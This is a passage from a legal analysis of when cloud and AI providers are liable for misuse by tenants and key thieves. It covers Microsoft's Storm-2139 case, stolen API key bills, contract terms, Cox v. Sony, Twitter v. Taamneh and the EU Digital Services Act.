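The group also used services from Amazon, the network company Cloudflare and the two organizations that run the .org and .net web address registries. Microsoft called all of them victims in its complaint. A celebrity whose image the group had faked might instead have asked whether any of these companies, or Microsoft, should have stopped the group sooner. The registries are in Virginia, which helped Microsoft argue that the court had jurisdiction. An American court has little power over a person in Iran, but it can order an American registry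 to take away that person's web address.

Microsoft's *Disrupting cyberthreats since 2008*, a list of its legal actions up to June 2026, reports the seizure of the group's web domains but no judgment, payment or arrest. Microsoft would probably have announced any such success, since the list includes prison sentences and fines of about $30,000 in Egypt for members of another group Microsoft had pursued. In February 2025, Microsoft said it was preparing to refer the Storm-2139 case to police in the United States and abroad.

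### Who could be found and who could pay

Microsoft had the most trouble finding the end users. It had only online aliases for four of them and only a likely country (Argentina, Paraguay or Denmark) for the other three. It identified people in Illinois and Florida but kept their names secret to avoid disrupting possible criminal investigations. It also dropped its claims against the person in Illinois but kept the right to sue again. These two would have been the easiest defendants to collect money from, so Microsoft put possible prosecution ahead of compensation.

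Collecting from the four named defendants would be difficult even if Microsoft won. Iran will not enforce an American judgment for Microsoft. English courts generally enforce American judgments only if the defendant was in the United States when the case began or took part in the case. British law also forbids them to enforce tripled damages, which Microsoft sought under the racketeering law. Microsoft might have to sue Krysiak again in England. Trying to collect would not be worth the cost if the defendants have little money, and the complaint does not estimate their profits.

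The account holders were much easier to find, because Microsoft already had their names and payment details. Some were companies in Pennsylvania and New Jersey. Microsoft alleged that the group had knowingly drained these customers' balances, but it sought damages only for itself. It did not say in the complaint whether it had refunded the customers. If it hadn't, they paid for images they never requested, and a victory for Microsoft would not automatically have repaid them.

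### The bill for stolen use

Other thefts have led to large bills. ITPro's *Hackers ran up a $600,000 AI bill after swiping API keys* reports that a thief used a key stolen from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, to run up about $600,000 in charges over three weeks. METR didn't notice because its own experiments use so much AI. A team of three developers in Mexico usually spent $180 a month on Google's AI services, but in February 2026 somebody used their key to spend $82,000 in two days. Maruccia's *A stolen Gemini API key turned a $180 bill into $82,000* reports the team's claim that Google had not offered to reduce the bill.

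METR was better placed than its provider to recognize the theft, since only METR knew which experiments it was running. In the Mexican case, Google could have seen that the account was spending 455 times its usual monthly amount. A limit of ten times the usual bill would have stopped the charges at $1,800. Google may also have contributed to the theft. KPMG, citing news reports, describes a default setting that could let old, publicly visible keys for services such as Google Maps also access Google's AI models. A developer who had safely published a Maps key years earlier might not have known that other people could now use it to run up an AI bill.

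A strict spending limit could also cut off service to lawful customers, such as a small company whose app suddenly becomes popular. Gridinsoft's *AI Token Jacking* notes that many accounts allow usage to grow automatically so that legitimate work doesn't stop. A provider could set a low limit by default and let customers raise it, which would protect small accounts without constraining those that expect to grow.

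US law limits a credit card holder's liability for unauthorized charges to $50. Cloud customers have no equivalent protection, and the card rule may not help a customer who agreed to pay for everything charged to the account. The rules for business bank transfers might be a better model. If a thief sends money from a company's account, the bank usually bears the loss unless the two had agreed on a commercially reasonable security procedure and the bank followed it. A similar rule for AI accounts would give providers a reason to watch for sudden changes in spending, while customers who ignored sensible precautions could still have to pay.

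Nobody has published a reliable total for stolen AI access. In November 2026 the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reported "a marked rise" since September in cyberattacks that use AI. According to *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026), the NCSC named "illegal API resellers" among the reasons such attacks had become cheap. The NCSC also listed cheap open models as an alternative, so the report does not show how many attackers were using stolen accounts.

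The security company Sysdig found an underground marketplace that sold access to hijacked AI accounts through Telegram and Discord. Another security company, Gridinsoft, summarizes research by the security group Unit 42 on stolen keys that supplied cut-price resale services and led to bills of nearly $1 million. These companies sell protection against such thefts, so they have a reason to emphasize the worst cases. An anonymous tipster told Microsoft's lawyers that one service had more than 3,500 users, but Microsoft suspected that some of the people writing to its lawyers were members of the group trying to shift blame.

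### What the contracts say

Cloud contracts put most of the risk of misuse on the account holder. Under the terms Microsoft quoted in its complaint, the customer controls its end users' access and "is responsible for any use of the Products that does not comply". Customers may not rent or lend the service to others unless Microsoft allows it, as it does for authorized resellers.

The table compares Microsoft's terms with the standard Amazon Web Services and Google Cloud terms as they stood in 2025. Large customers often negotiate their own terms.

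| | Microsoft | Amazon Web Services | Google Cloud |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acceptable use | No unlawful use; AI services may not make sexually explicit content, even if lawful | No illegal or fraudulent use, or hacking | No illegal use, hacking or violation of others' rights |
| Use of the account | Customer answers for its end users' violations | Customer answers for all activity, authorized or not, unless Amazon's breach of contract caused it | Customer answers for password security and any use of the account |
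| Suspension | For AI abuse, usually after a chance to explain or fix it, unless severe or repeated | Immediately on notice, if use is a security risk or may be fraudulent | Usually after 24 hours to correct a violation; immediately if Google suspects unauthorized access |
| Indemnity for outsiders' claims | Customer covers claims that its use broke the law or harmed someone | Customer covers claims about any use of its account | Customer covers claims about use that broke the acceptable use rules |
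| Cap on liability | About a year's fees | About a year's fees | About a year's fees |

Amazon's terms are the clearest about theft and the hardest on the customer. Microsoft's are more open to argument. A customer could argue that a thief is not one of its "end users", since those are people whose access the customer is supposed to control. Microsoft could reply that the customer failed to control access because it exposed its key, so it would matter how the key was stolen. Microsoft said in its 2025 statement that the group had collected exposed credentials from public sources, but said in the complaint that it didn't know how the group had obtained all of them.

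Liability caps are especially hard on small customers. The Mexican team normally spent $2,160 a year. If Google's default setting had caused the theft, a cap of one year's fees might limit the team's damages to that amount, against a bill of $82,000. The team would do better to argue that it never owed the $82,000. The caps generally don't limit what a customer owes for using the service or must pay under an indemnity.

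Suspension can also hurt the victim of a theft. Microsoft's software checks prompts and results for abuse, and employees may review whatever it flags. If they confirm repeated abuse, Microsoft emails the customer. When the account's key was stolen, the customer has done nothing wrong and may first learn of the theft from that email. Disabling the stolen key usually stops the abuse with less disruption than suspending the whole account, though the customer's own software will stop working until it has a new key. Microsoft ended the thefts described in its complaint by canceling and replacing customers' credentials.

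Microsoft lets some customers with sensitive data turn off this monitoring. It then does not store their prompts, which it otherwise keeps for up to thirty days, so there is less evidence if someone steals one of their keys.

### Outsiders and regulators

A contract generally binds only those who agreed to it. A celebrity whose image a Storm-2139 user faked never accepted Microsoft's cap on liability, so she could sue Microsoft for the full harm, but she would have to show that Microsoft had broken a legal duty to her. Microsoft's content rules and monitoring might help show what it could have prevented, but a promise to customers does not automatically create a duty to everyone else.

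She would have a stronger case against the person who made the image, if she could find them. In May 2025 the United States made it a crime to knowingly publish intimate images of real people without their consent, including images made with AI, but that law cannot apply to images published in 2024.

Suing the account holder for failing to protect its key would be harder. American courts are often reluctant to hold a careless company responsible for a stranger's deliberate crime unless the crime was foreseeable. A company that exposes a key should expect someone to run up charges on its account, but less clearly to make fake images of a celebrity. If the celebrity won a case against Amazon over images made through a stolen account, however, Amazon could try to use an indemnity to recover the money from the account holder, even if the account holder owed her nothing directly.

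A provider with an indemnity can still bear most of a loss if the party that promised to cover it can't pay. Suppose the hospitals in the invented case won $20 million from the cloud provider, and the reseller had promised to cover such claims but had only $1 million. The provider would owe the hospitals the full $20 million and would bear at least $19 million of it.

These contracts don't bind regulators either. A provider can require its customers to obey sanctions law, but the US Treasury can still penalize the provider for a violation. One of the people Microsoft accused of using stolen access appeared to live in Iran, where American companies generally need permission to provide services. The Treasury can impose civil fines on a company that didn't know it was violating sanctions, so even a provider whose services were stolen could in theory be fined. The Treasury would have little reason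 to do this unless the provider had ignored repeated logins from Iran.

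## Internet providers and their subscribers: Cox v. Sony

Cox Communications sells internet access to millions of American subscribers. In 2013 and 2014, record companies sent it more than 163,000 notices that subscribers were sharing pirated music, and it cut off 32 subscribers for infringement. A jury ordered Cox to pay $1 billion. On March 25, 2026, the US Supreme Court unanimously overturned the verdict in Cox Communications v. Sony Music Entertainment. Like Cox, cloud providers sell a general service and have to decide whether to keep a tenant when somebody complains.

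### The notices and the verdict

The record companies' agent searched for people offering music over BitTorrent, a method of exchanging files directly between users' computers. The agent could report only their IP addresses. Cox could match an address to an account, but not to the person who had used it.

Ochoa (2026), in *U.S. Supreme Court Narrows Secondary Liability in Copyright Law*, describes Cox's response to infringement notices as a 13-strike policy that began with polite requests and ended with termination. Cox received at least 163,148 notices, or about 5,100 for each subscriber it terminated, according to Morrison Foerster's *Supreme Court Narrows Internet Service Providers’ Potential Liability for Contributory Copyright Infringement*. During the same two years, Cox disconnected hundreds of thousands of subscribers for not paying their bills.

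The verdict could be so large because the record companies, like Microsoft in its lawsuit, did not have to prove their loss. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Supreme Court Limits Secondary Copyright Liability for Internet Service Providers* (2026), a court can award $750 to $30,000 for each work, or up to $150,000 if the infringement was willful. The jury awarded slightly less than $100,000 for each of 10,017 works, but the total could have been anywhere from about $7.5 million to about $1.5 billion. A provider facing that range has good reason to disconnect customers on weak evidence.

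The jury had found Cox liable on two theories. Under vicarious liability, a company is liable for infringement that it profits from directly and has the right and ability to stop, even if it doesn't know about the infringement. The appeals court rejected this theory because subscribers paid Cox the same flat monthly fee whether or not they infringed. Under contributory liability, as lower courts then understood it, a company is liable if it knows about the infringement and materially contributes to it. The appeals court upheld this part of the verdict because Cox had kept serving known repeat infringers to avoid losing revenue. The Supreme Court declined to hear the record companies' appeal on vicarious liability and heard only Cox's appeal on contributory liability.

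### The holding

Justice Clarence Thomas, writing for seven justices, held that a provider is contributorily liable only if it intended customers to use its service to infringe. A copyright owner can prove that intent only by showing that the provider induced infringement, meaning it actively encouraged infringement through specific acts, or that it sold a service "tailored to" infringement, meaning one with no substantial or commercially significant lawful use.

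Both routes come from earlier cases. In 2005 the Court ruled against Grokster, which distributed file-sharing software and had courted former users of Napster, a music-sharing service shut down after losing in court. In 1984 it had ruled for Sony, then a defendant, because people could lawfully use its Betamax video recorder to record television programs and watch them later. Cox had not promoted piracy, and an internet connection has many lawful uses. The Court therefore held that knowing about infringers and continuing to serve them was not enough to make Cox liable.

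Thomas reasoned that the Copyright Act does not expressly make anyone liable for another person's infringement, and that Congress ordinarily says so when it wants such liability. The Court was therefore unwilling to extend liability beyond its own precedents. *The Cox Shock* (Rub, 2026) argues that the opinion "essentially dismantled" the test of knowledge plus material contribution, which lower courts had used for decades.

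Ochoa objects that the Court treated a service like a product. After Sony sold a video recorder, it had no further dealings with the buyer and no way to learn which buyers would infringe. A service provider has a continuing relationship with its customers, so it can learn that one is infringing and stop serving that customer. The objection is even stronger for a cloud provider, which can take back a tenant's machines within minutes.

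### Justice Sotomayor's disagreement

Justice Sonia Sotomayor, joined by Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson, agreed that Cox should win but thought the majority had narrowed the law needlessly. She argued that the Court had never said inducement and tailored services were the only grounds for liability. In Grokster, the Court had said that the Betamax decision did not displace other theories based on fault. She would have kept liability for aiding and abetting, which applies to a person who helps someone else commit a wrong and intends the wrong to succeed. A court can sometimes infer that intent if the helper knew the wrong was substantially certain to follow.

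In Sotomayor's view, Cox did not know enough for a court to infer intent. After three notices about a family's connection, it still could not tell which member of the household was responsible, or whether a neighbor had the Wi-Fi password. Cox also sold connections to university housing, hospitals and regional internet providers with thousands of users of their own.

Her approach would probably be harder on a cloud provider than on Cox. If one tenant has 1,024 chips to itself, a detailed complaint about those machines identifies a single customer. But if the provider rents the machines to a reseller, its position is much like Cox's with a regional internet provider. Like other tests based on knowledge, her approach could reward a provider for not asking who a reseller's customers are. The majority's rule mostly avoids this problem in copyright cases, because knowing about an infringer does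 not by itself make a provider liable.

### The copyright safe harbor

Sotomayor also warned that the decision would make the copyright safe harbor obsolete. Congress created the safe harbor, section 512 of the copyright statute, in the Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA) of 1998. It protects online companies that carry internet traffic, store temporary copies to speed up access, host customers' material or link to material elsewhere from damages for customers' infringement through those services.

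To qualify, a company must adopt and reasonably implement a policy of terminating repeat infringers "in appropriate circumstances". The act does not set a number of strikes. Cox lost the protection in an earlier case because it largely failed to enforce its policy.

Hosting companies must also follow a notice-and-takedown procedure. The copyright owner sends a notice identifying the work and the infringing material, and the host must promptly remove the material or block access to it. If the customer formally objects, the host generally restores the material after 10 to 14 business days unless the owner sues. Even without a notice, a host must act if it learns of specific infringement or of facts that make infringement obvious, but it does not have to search for infringement. It loses protection if it profits directly from infringement it has the right and ability to control. European law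 also protects hosts on certain conditions, and its protection extends beyond copyright.

This procedure suits a website with one stolen photograph better than a rented AI cluster. A provider that finds a tenant's pirated books on its disks can delete them. But under confidential computing the provider can't read the tenant's data, so it might have to shut down the tenant's whole job. It is also unclear whether the safe harbor covers copies a tenant makes while training a model, because the hosting provision covers infringement that happens "by reason of the storage" of a user's material.

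The majority answered the warning that the safe harbor would become obsolete by saying that it only gives companies a defense. Failing to meet its conditions does not by itself make a company liable. This reads the statute correctly, but it doesn't explain why an internet access provider would still pay people to process notices. Such a provider now has little reason to fear contributory liability, and its flat fees protect it from vicarious liability, at least under the appeals court's reasoning.

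Hosts have more reason to keep following the safe harbor rules. Ochoa points out that they can still face vicarious liability, or direct liability for infringing copies on their own servers, and neither requires knowledge of the infringement. Perkins Coie's *Supreme Court Narrows Contributory Copyright Infringement Liability for Service Providers* predicts that most providers will keep following the rules as extra protection. The Congressional Research Service suggests that Congress could make some of the safe harbor conditions mandatory.

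Cloud providers usually charge by use, so they can earn money directly from a tenant's infringement. Suppose a tenant rents 100 chips for a 30-day month at $2 per chip-hour and uses them only to generate copies of a studio's films. The provider earns $144,000 that it would lose if the infringement stopped. Cox had no comparable income. The provider could reply that it charges every tenant the same rate and that no tenant chose it for the ability to infringe. The appeals court accepted a similar argument about Cox subscribers who paid more for heavy data use, but those subscribers might have been streaming films lawfully.

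### Twitter v. Taamneh

Sotomayor's preferred test resembles one the Court applied to social media companies in *Twitter, Inc. v. Taamneh* (2023). In 2017 a gunman acting for the terrorist group ISIS killed 39 people at an Istanbul nightclub. One victim's family sued Facebook, Twitter and Google under a US law that lets victims of terrorism sue anyone who "aids and abets, by knowingly providing substantial assistance". The family said the companies had known for years that ISIS used their platforms to recruit and raise money, and had done too little to remove the group. The Court unanimously rejected the claim.

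Congress had told courts to follow Halberstam v. Welch, a 1983 case about a burglar who killed a man during a break-in. The burglar's partner had kept the books and handled the money for his trade in stolen goods. An appeals court held her liable for the killing, although she had neither been there nor planned it. Under the court's test, a helper was liable if the person she helped committed a wrongful act, she was generally aware of her part in something illegal, and she knowingly gave substantial help. To decide whether help was substantial, the court considered the nature of the wrong, the amount and duration of the help, whether the helper was present, her relationship to the wrongdoer and her state of mind.

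In Taamneh, the Court allowed strong proof of knowledge to make up for weaker proof of assistance, and vice versa. It looked for evidence of "conscious, voluntary, and culpable participation" in the wrong. The companies knew about ISIS but dealt with it at arm's length, as they did with billions of other users. The family did not allege that the companies had given ISIS special treatment or that the gunman had planned the attack on their platforms. The family mainly complained that the companies had failed to act, but identified no duty to terminate customers who misused the service.

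A plaintiff has to prove different things under the two decisions.

| | Cox | Taamneh |
|---|---|---|
| Kind of claim | Contributory copyright infringement | Aiding and abetting terrorism; other courts borrow the reasoning |
| What the court examines | What the provider sells and whether it encourages infringement | How knowingly and how much the provider helped with the wrong |
| Provider knows of the misuse and does nothing | Not liable on that ground alone | Usually not liable, unless the proof of knowledge and help is very strong |
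| General service, but special help for one wrongdoer | Unclear, unless the help counts as encouragement | Possibly liable |
| Link to a particular wrong | Encouragement can make the provider liable for the infringement that results | Usually needs a link to that wrong, unless the provider's help was pervasive |

Victims can use the aiding and abetting test only where the law allows such a claim. Many US states allow one for ordinary wrongs such as fraud or property damage. In *Cisco Systems v. Doe*, the plaintiffs said that Cisco had developed surveillance technology that let the Chinese government identify and arrest them because of their religion. This alleged help was far more specific than providing a social media account. But the Supreme Court ruled in June 2026 that neither of the two human rights statutes they relied on allows private suits for aiding and abetting, according to White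 & Case's *U.S. Supreme Court closes the door on aiding-and-abetting liability*.

### Section 230

American internet companies often defend themselves with Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act of 1996, which bars courts from treating them as the publisher or speaker of information someone else provided. If a user posts a lie about a neighbor on Facebook, the neighbor can sue the user but generally not Facebook. The law has exceptions for federal criminal law and intellectual property, so it could not have helped Cox.

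A cloud provider probably fits the law's definition of an "interactive computer service", which includes systems that let many users access a server. Section 230 would protect it if a tenant's website defamed someone. It may not protect the provider against the hospitals in the invented case, which complain that the provider supplied the computing power to build a hacking tool, because that claim does not obviously treat the provider as a publisher. The provider could argue that the tool's code is information the tenant supplied. A company that offers its own AI model has a different problem, because a court may find that it helped create whatever the model wrote.

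In *Gonzalez v. Google LLC* (2023), a companion case to *Taamneh*, the Supreme Court declined to decide how far Section 230 extends because the plaintiffs seemed likely to lose anyway. The appeals court had held that Section 230 barred most of the claims, but not those alleging that Google had shared advertising revenue with ISIS, because they concerned payments rather than publishing.

### Three AI cloud providers

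Suppose a film studio and the hospitals both sue an AI cloud provider in an American court. One of the provider's tenants runs a service that generates clips of the studio's characters, and another trained the model that attacked the hospitals.

If the provider only ignored notices about both tenants, the studio would probably lose its contributory claim. Its best remaining claim would be vicarious liability, because the provider charges by the chip-hour. The hospitals would struggle too, since ignoring an email is the kind of inaction that failed to support liability in Taamneh. But they could point out that reserving 1,024 chips for one tenant for sixty days is far more help than hosting a free social media account. If the provider renewed the rental after a detailed warning, the hospitals could also call the renewal a new act of assistance. Their claim would be much stronger if the warning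 described the planned attacks than if it only described the tenant as suspicious.

Suppose the provider had advertised on piracy forums that it throws away copyright complaints and welcomes services that copy films. The studio could argue inducement without having to show that the provider knew about this tenant. The advertisement's wording matters, because a promise of privacy or "no questions asked" could also attract legitimate customers, such as a hospital or a law firm. An advertisement aimed at pirates would do little to support the claims of the hospitals harmed in the attack. One aimed at hackers would be good evidence of the provider's state of mind. The hospitals would still have to connect the provider's help to the attack, or show that the provider helped hackers so systematically that it took part in everything they did.

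The hospitals would have the strongest case against a provider that gave a known abuser special help, such as moving the tenant to new IP addresses whenever victims blocked the old ones, or assigning an engineer to make the hacking model run faster. If the provider knew what the model was for, this help would look much more like keeping the burglar's books than like running a social network. A volume discount that every large customer gets would add little to the hospitals' case.

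The studio's case against a provider that gave special help is harder to predict. If the provider's engineers helped the infringing service run faster but never encouraged it to infringe, a court that read Cox literally might find neither inducement nor a tailored service. That would be strange, because the provider would have done more to help the infringement than one that only placed an advertisement. The studio would argue that custom help for a known infringer is a specific act of encouragement. Under Sotomayor's approach, it could argue more simply that the provider knowingly aided the infringement.

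### Lower courts since March 2026

Most of the lawsuits against internet access providers ended quickly. Van der Sar's *RCN Urges Judge to Toss the Major Labels' 'Last' Piracy Liability Lawsuit* reports that the record companies dropped their cases against Verizon and Altice within weeks. RCN, an access provider, says the case against it is the only one of its kind still pending.

The Supreme Court also vacated a judgment against RCN's sister company, Grande, and told the appeals court to reconsider it. In July, Grande asked the appeals court to rule in its favor outright, arguing that the copyright owner must prove the provider encouraged infringement and that the provider doesn't have to show it discouraged it (Grande Communications, 2026). In August, the record companies offered to abandon the $46.8 million case.

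At least one court has read Cox more narrowly. In Michael Grecco Productions v. Twitter, a photographer said Twitter had done nothing about more than 100 takedown notices he had sent about his pictures. Six days after the Cox decision, the judge let the case continue. Frankfurt Kurnit's *How Courts Are Starting to Apply Cox* (2026) explains that the judge distinguished the two companies because Cox had at least tried to discourage infringement. That distinction is hard to reconcile with the Supreme Court's opinion. Thomas did mention Cox's warnings, but as evidence that it hadn't encouraged piracy, and he repeated an earlier statement that failing to prevent infringement is not enough by itself to create liability. If other judges follow the Grecco decision, a provider that ignores every notice will be in a worse position than one with a weak policy.

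Nazemian v. NVIDIA is closer to AI infrastructure. The writers who sued say that Nvidia gave customers scripts for downloading and preparing The Pile, a training dataset that included pirated books. Nvidia replied that the scripts were part of a general toolkit for building AI models, with many lawful uses. In May 2026 the judge refused to dismiss the claim, because the writers had plausibly alleged that the scripts themselves had no lawful use. Whether courts judge the scripts or the whole toolkit could decide many cases. A cloud provider that rents out general-purpose chips is fairly safe, but one that also offers a ready-made template for downloading pirated films might be liable for the template. Both the Nvidia and Grecco rulings came before trial, when judges assume that the plaintiff's allegations are true, so neither company has lost.

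Virtual Systems, a Ukrainian hosting company that advertised to pirates by marketing some servers as "DMCA-Ignored", has failed to use Cox to escape a $41.85 million judgment (Van der Sar, *Judge Won't Let 'DMCA-Ignored' Host Use Cox Ruling to Escape $42m Judgment*). The American television company DISH said that the host had ignored more than 500 notices about pirate streams, and won by default when the host did not appear in court. When the host later cited Cox, the judge replied that a change in the law does not normally reopen a final judgment, and that vicarious liability supported this one anyway. She did not decide whether the advertising amounted to inducement.

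The host's lawyer said that the judgment also led a Seattle data center to evict his client, after DISH presented the court's order there. A data center owner can therefore end up enforcing a court order even if it is not liable for anything.

AI companies are now arguing over Cox in their own cases. Law360's *Disney, Warner Fight AI Co.'s Bid To Trim Copyright Case* reports that the image generator Midjourney has used Cox to try to narrow the studios' lawsuit against it. The studios reply that they can still sue over intentionally promoting infringement. Midjourney also runs its own model, so part of the dispute may be about whether Midjourney itself is the infringer, which Cox does not address.

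Trademark law may be stricter than copyright law. Under a 1982 Supreme Court decision, a supplier is liable if it continues to supply someone it knows, or has reason to know, is infringing a trademark. Ochoa notes that this is nearly the same standard the Court rejected for copyright, and expects defendants to challenge it. Unless they succeed, a provider that ignores notices about a tenant selling fake Disney products could be liable for the tenant's use of Disney's name but not for the copied drawings.

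### Why export fines are a separate matter

A cloud provider cannot use Cox v. Sony to defend itself against an export fine from the Commerce Department. The record companies sought to hold Cox liable for its subscribers' infringement, but an operator that gives a Chinese-owned tenant too many chips without a license commits a violation itself. The Commerce Department does not have to show that the operator encouraged the tenant to do anything or that the tenant did any harm.

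Thomas's reasoning also helps the government when it pursues a company for somebody else's export violation. He refused to expand liability that Congress had not written into the Copyright Act, but the 2018 export control act expressly forbids companies to cause, aid, abet, induce or "permit" a violation. "Permit" could cover a provider that simply lets a customer's violation continue. The copyright safe harbor does not apply to export law, and Section 230 is a poor fit because an export fine has nothing to do with publishing.

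The difference matters most for a provider that has stopped reading complaints. Suppose the Japanese operator from the earlier example receives one email reporting that a tenant is copying films, and another with company records showing that a reseller's customer belongs to a group in Shenzhen. The operator deletes both and renews the two rentals. Cox would give it a good defense against the film studio's contributory claim. But if the Shenzhen group's chips put the site over the licensing threshold, the second email would be evidence that the operator knew it needed a license, and deleting it would help prove conscious disregard. A provider that closes its complaints office because of Cox may save money on handling copyright notices but miss warnings that matter under export law.

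## Hosting companies in Europe: protection from liability and the ban on general monitoring

Under the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Services Act* (2022), or DSA, a cloud provider that deletes complaints unread can lose its protection from liability for what its tenants store. The DSA covers almost every kind of wrong, from defamation to fraud, while American law has separate rules for copyright and for most other content. The DSA applies to services offered to customers in the EU, wherever the provider is based.

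The act can only remove liability, so anyone who wants damages from a provider must first find a rule in another law, usually a national one, that makes the provider liable.

### The three protected services

Articles 4 to 6 protect three kinds of service. The first is "mere conduit", which means carrying customers' information over a network or connecting them to one, as Cox does. Whatever it knows about its customers, the provider is not liable if it does not start the transmission, choose who receives it, or select or change the information. The second is caching, the temporary copying that lets a content delivery network serve a website faster. To be protected, a caching provider must, among other conditions, remove its copy once it knows that the original has been taken down or that an authority has ordered it taken down.

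The last is hosting, which means storing information that a customer provides, at the customer's request. A host keeps its protection as long as it has no actual knowledge of illegal activity or content. To be protected from claims for damages, it must also be unaware of facts that make the illegality apparent. Once it learns of the problem, it must act "expeditiously" to remove the content or block access to it. The act sets no deadline in hours or days. General awareness that some customers store illegal material does not count as knowledge.

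A host is not protected from liability if the customer acts under the host's authority or control, or if the host deliberately works with a customer to break the law. It also loses protection if it plays an active role that gives it knowledge of the information or control over it. Offering encryption does not by itself count as helping criminals, so a provider can probably sell confidential computing without losing protection. Courts can still order a protected host to stop or prevent a violation.

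Article 7 addresses the worry that a company that looks for misuse will be worse off than one that doesn't. A provider does not lose its protection solely because it makes careful, good-faith checks for illegal content. But if the checks turn up a fraud, the provider now knows about it and has to act, so it still has some reason not to look.

### What a host owes to complainants and customers

Every host must let anyone report illegal content electronically. A report establishes that the host knows about the illegal content if a careful host could recognize the illegality "without a detailed legal examination". A link to a plainly illegal image would meet that test, while a claim that a tenant's software infringes a patent usually would not.

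A host that removes a customer's content or suspends an account for illegal content or a breach of its terms must give the customer specific reasons. These include the facts, the legal or contractual ground, any use of automation and how to challenge the decision. The host can send the reasons at the moment it suspends the account, so a tenant in the middle of a training run is not entitled to a warning. The host must also enforce its terms diligently, objectively and proportionately.

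Customers of online platforms such as Instagram, which are hosts that spread information to the public, can also complain to the company free of charge for at least six months and take the dispute to an independent body, whose decisions are not binding. The act's recitals, the introductory paragraphs that guide its interpretation, say that cloud services acting as infrastructure are not in themselves platforms. A start-up that loses access to 500 chips may therefore have to go to court.

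### Whether rented chips count as hosting

The definition of hosting mentions storage but not computation. A cloud provider can point to the recitals, which list cloud computing as an example of hosting and refer to the "storage and computing services" underlying websites. Every AI job also stores something, such as the tenant's data, code or partly trained model.

A claimant can reply that Article 6 only removes liability "for the information stored", and that a recital can't override an article. Under the recitals, classification also depends on a service's technical functions and is decided case by case. If a company offers several services, the act applies only to those within its scope. A court could therefore shield the provider from liability for its storage service but not for its computing service.

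The Court of Justice, the EU's highest court, does not appear to have ruled on rented AI chips. The provider's argument is strongest for a bare machine on which the tenant installs everything, because the provider's role is then about as passive as a web host's. The argument is much weaker for a provider that runs its own model, because the customer supplies the prompt but not the answer. The European Commission added ChatGPT to its list of very large search engines in August 2026, according to *Digital Services Act* (Peers, 2026). The Digital Services Act defines a search engine as an intermediary service, but the listing does not settle who is responsible for the sentences ChatGPT writes.

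### A tenant storing unlawful images

Suppose an Irish cloud provider rents a bare-metal server to a Polish company that is building an image generator. A hotline reports to the provider that the server's disk holds images of child sexual abuse and gives their exact location. Because the images are plainly illegal, the report gives the provider knowledge of illegal content.

The provider can't delete the files without getting into the tenant's system, and under confidential computing it couldn't read them. It can disconnect the machine, though that also blocks access to everything lawful on it. If it disconnects the machine the same day, a victim should not be able to recover damages from it for storing the images, but it loses its protection from liability if it waits three weeks for the rental to end. It must also inform the police promptly, because hosts have to report suspected crimes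 that threaten a person's life or safety.

If the Polish company rented through a reseller, then under the recitals, requests for action should preferably go first to the company that can act against the specific files. But the reseller is probably a host too, and each company has to act once it knows about the files. The cloud provider would send its reasons to the reseller because it has no contact details for the Polish company, and the reseller would owe the Polish company its own explanation.

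### A tenant training a model for fraud

Suppose a tenant in Portugal rents 64 chips for a month and trains a model to imitate the voices of bank employees. Criminals use the model to cheat pensioners out of €3 million, and the pensioners sue the provider for supplying the computing power.

The provider would argue that the recordings, the code and the finished model were all information it stored for the tenant, and that it knew of no illegal activity. The pensioners would reply that their complaint is about a month of computation, not storage. If the court agrees with them, the provider loses its protection, but the pensioners still need a claim under national law. They would usually have to prove fault, which would be difficult because a month's rental of 64 chips looks like thousands of others.

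A detailed warning to the provider would help the victims more than winning the argument over whether its service counts as storage. If a bank's security team writes in the second week that the tenant is using stolen recordings of customer calls, and encloses samples, a careful provider can recognize the crime. A message saying only that the tenant clones voices would not be enough, because people losing their speech to illness also use cloned voices. After the detailed warning, the provider should stop the job and keep the evidence. Otherwise it loses the hosting protection, if it had any, and will find it much harder to deny fault.

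### The ban on general monitoring

Article 8 rules out any general obligation on these providers to monitor the information they transmit or store, or to actively look for signs of illegal activity. Providers may still monitor voluntarily, and a court may order a provider to monitor a particular customer.

A national law that made cloud providers scan every tenant's files for fraud would almost certainly break the ban on general monitoring. Identity checks at sign-up and a duty to report every rental above a certain number of chips probably would not, because the provider would be recording facts about its own sales. Monitoring power use to find hidden training runs is harder to classify. The provider would not read any of the tenant's information, but if the training were unlawful, it would be searching all its customers for signs of illegal activity.

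The dispute over storage also affects the ban on general monitoring. If renting out chips is not hosting, neither the ban nor the protection from liability covers providers, and a national parliament could require much more intrusive checks, subject to other EU law.

Under Article 10, an order for information about a customer can cover only information that the provider controls and has already collected for its service. If a cloud provider never asked its reseller for the names of the reseller's customers, it has no names to provide.

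### Russmedia and Coyote

Two recent judgments have made lawyers ask how much of the hosting protection is left. In *Russmedia*, someone posted an advertisement on a Romanian online marketplace falsely offering a woman's sexual services, with her photographs and telephone number. The site removed it within an hour of her request, but copies had spread. In December 2025, the Court of Justice of the European Union ruled that the site was itself responsible for the personal data in the advertisement under the GDPR, the EU's data protection law (*Data protection*, 2025). Before publishing, the site had to identify advertisements containing sensitive data and check that the advertiser was the person concerned or had that person's explicit consent. The hosting protection did not exempt it from those duties.

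The ruling did not change the conditions for protection from liability. The law firm VISCHER, in *ECJ Russmedia ruling* (2025), attributes talk of the protection's end to a misunderstanding of the court's reasoning. Woods (2025), in *Image Rights and False Claims, Data Protection and Intermediary Immunity*, also concludes that immunity for unlawful content survives, but sees a tension between the ruling and the monitoring ban. The court said these checks are not general monitoring but did not explain why, even though a site may have to scan every advertisement to find the sensitive ones.

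An ordinary cloud provider processes tenants' data on their instructions, so it usually has fewer obligations under the GDPR than Russmedia had. But the court relied partly on terms that let Russmedia reuse customers' content and pass it to partners. A cloud provider whose terms let it train its own models on tenants' data would take a similar risk.

The Court of Justice of the European Union did narrow the protection on June 16, 2026, in a case about Coyote, a driving app that passes on users' reports of roadside police checks. The court's *Information society services* (2026) explains that, to be protected, a host must have neither knowledge of the information nor control over it. A company has control if its algorithm determines under what conditions, how and in which order of priority to rebroadcast the information. The case arose under the DSA's predecessor, a directive from 2000. *When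 Hosting Becomes Doing* (Baneke, Wolters and Ciusca, 2026) considers the judgment relevant to the DSA because the newer law largely adopted the same liability rules.

A German court has since ruled against Meta over fake investment advertisements. *Meta, Scam Ads and the Shrinking Scope of the Hosting Exemption* (Baneke, Wolters and Ciusca, 2026) reports that the financial education company Finanzfluss had flagged more than 250 infringements in one month and needed a full-time employee to find and report them. Meta removed the reported content, but new copies kept appearing, so a system based on notices offers little relief to a victim in that position.

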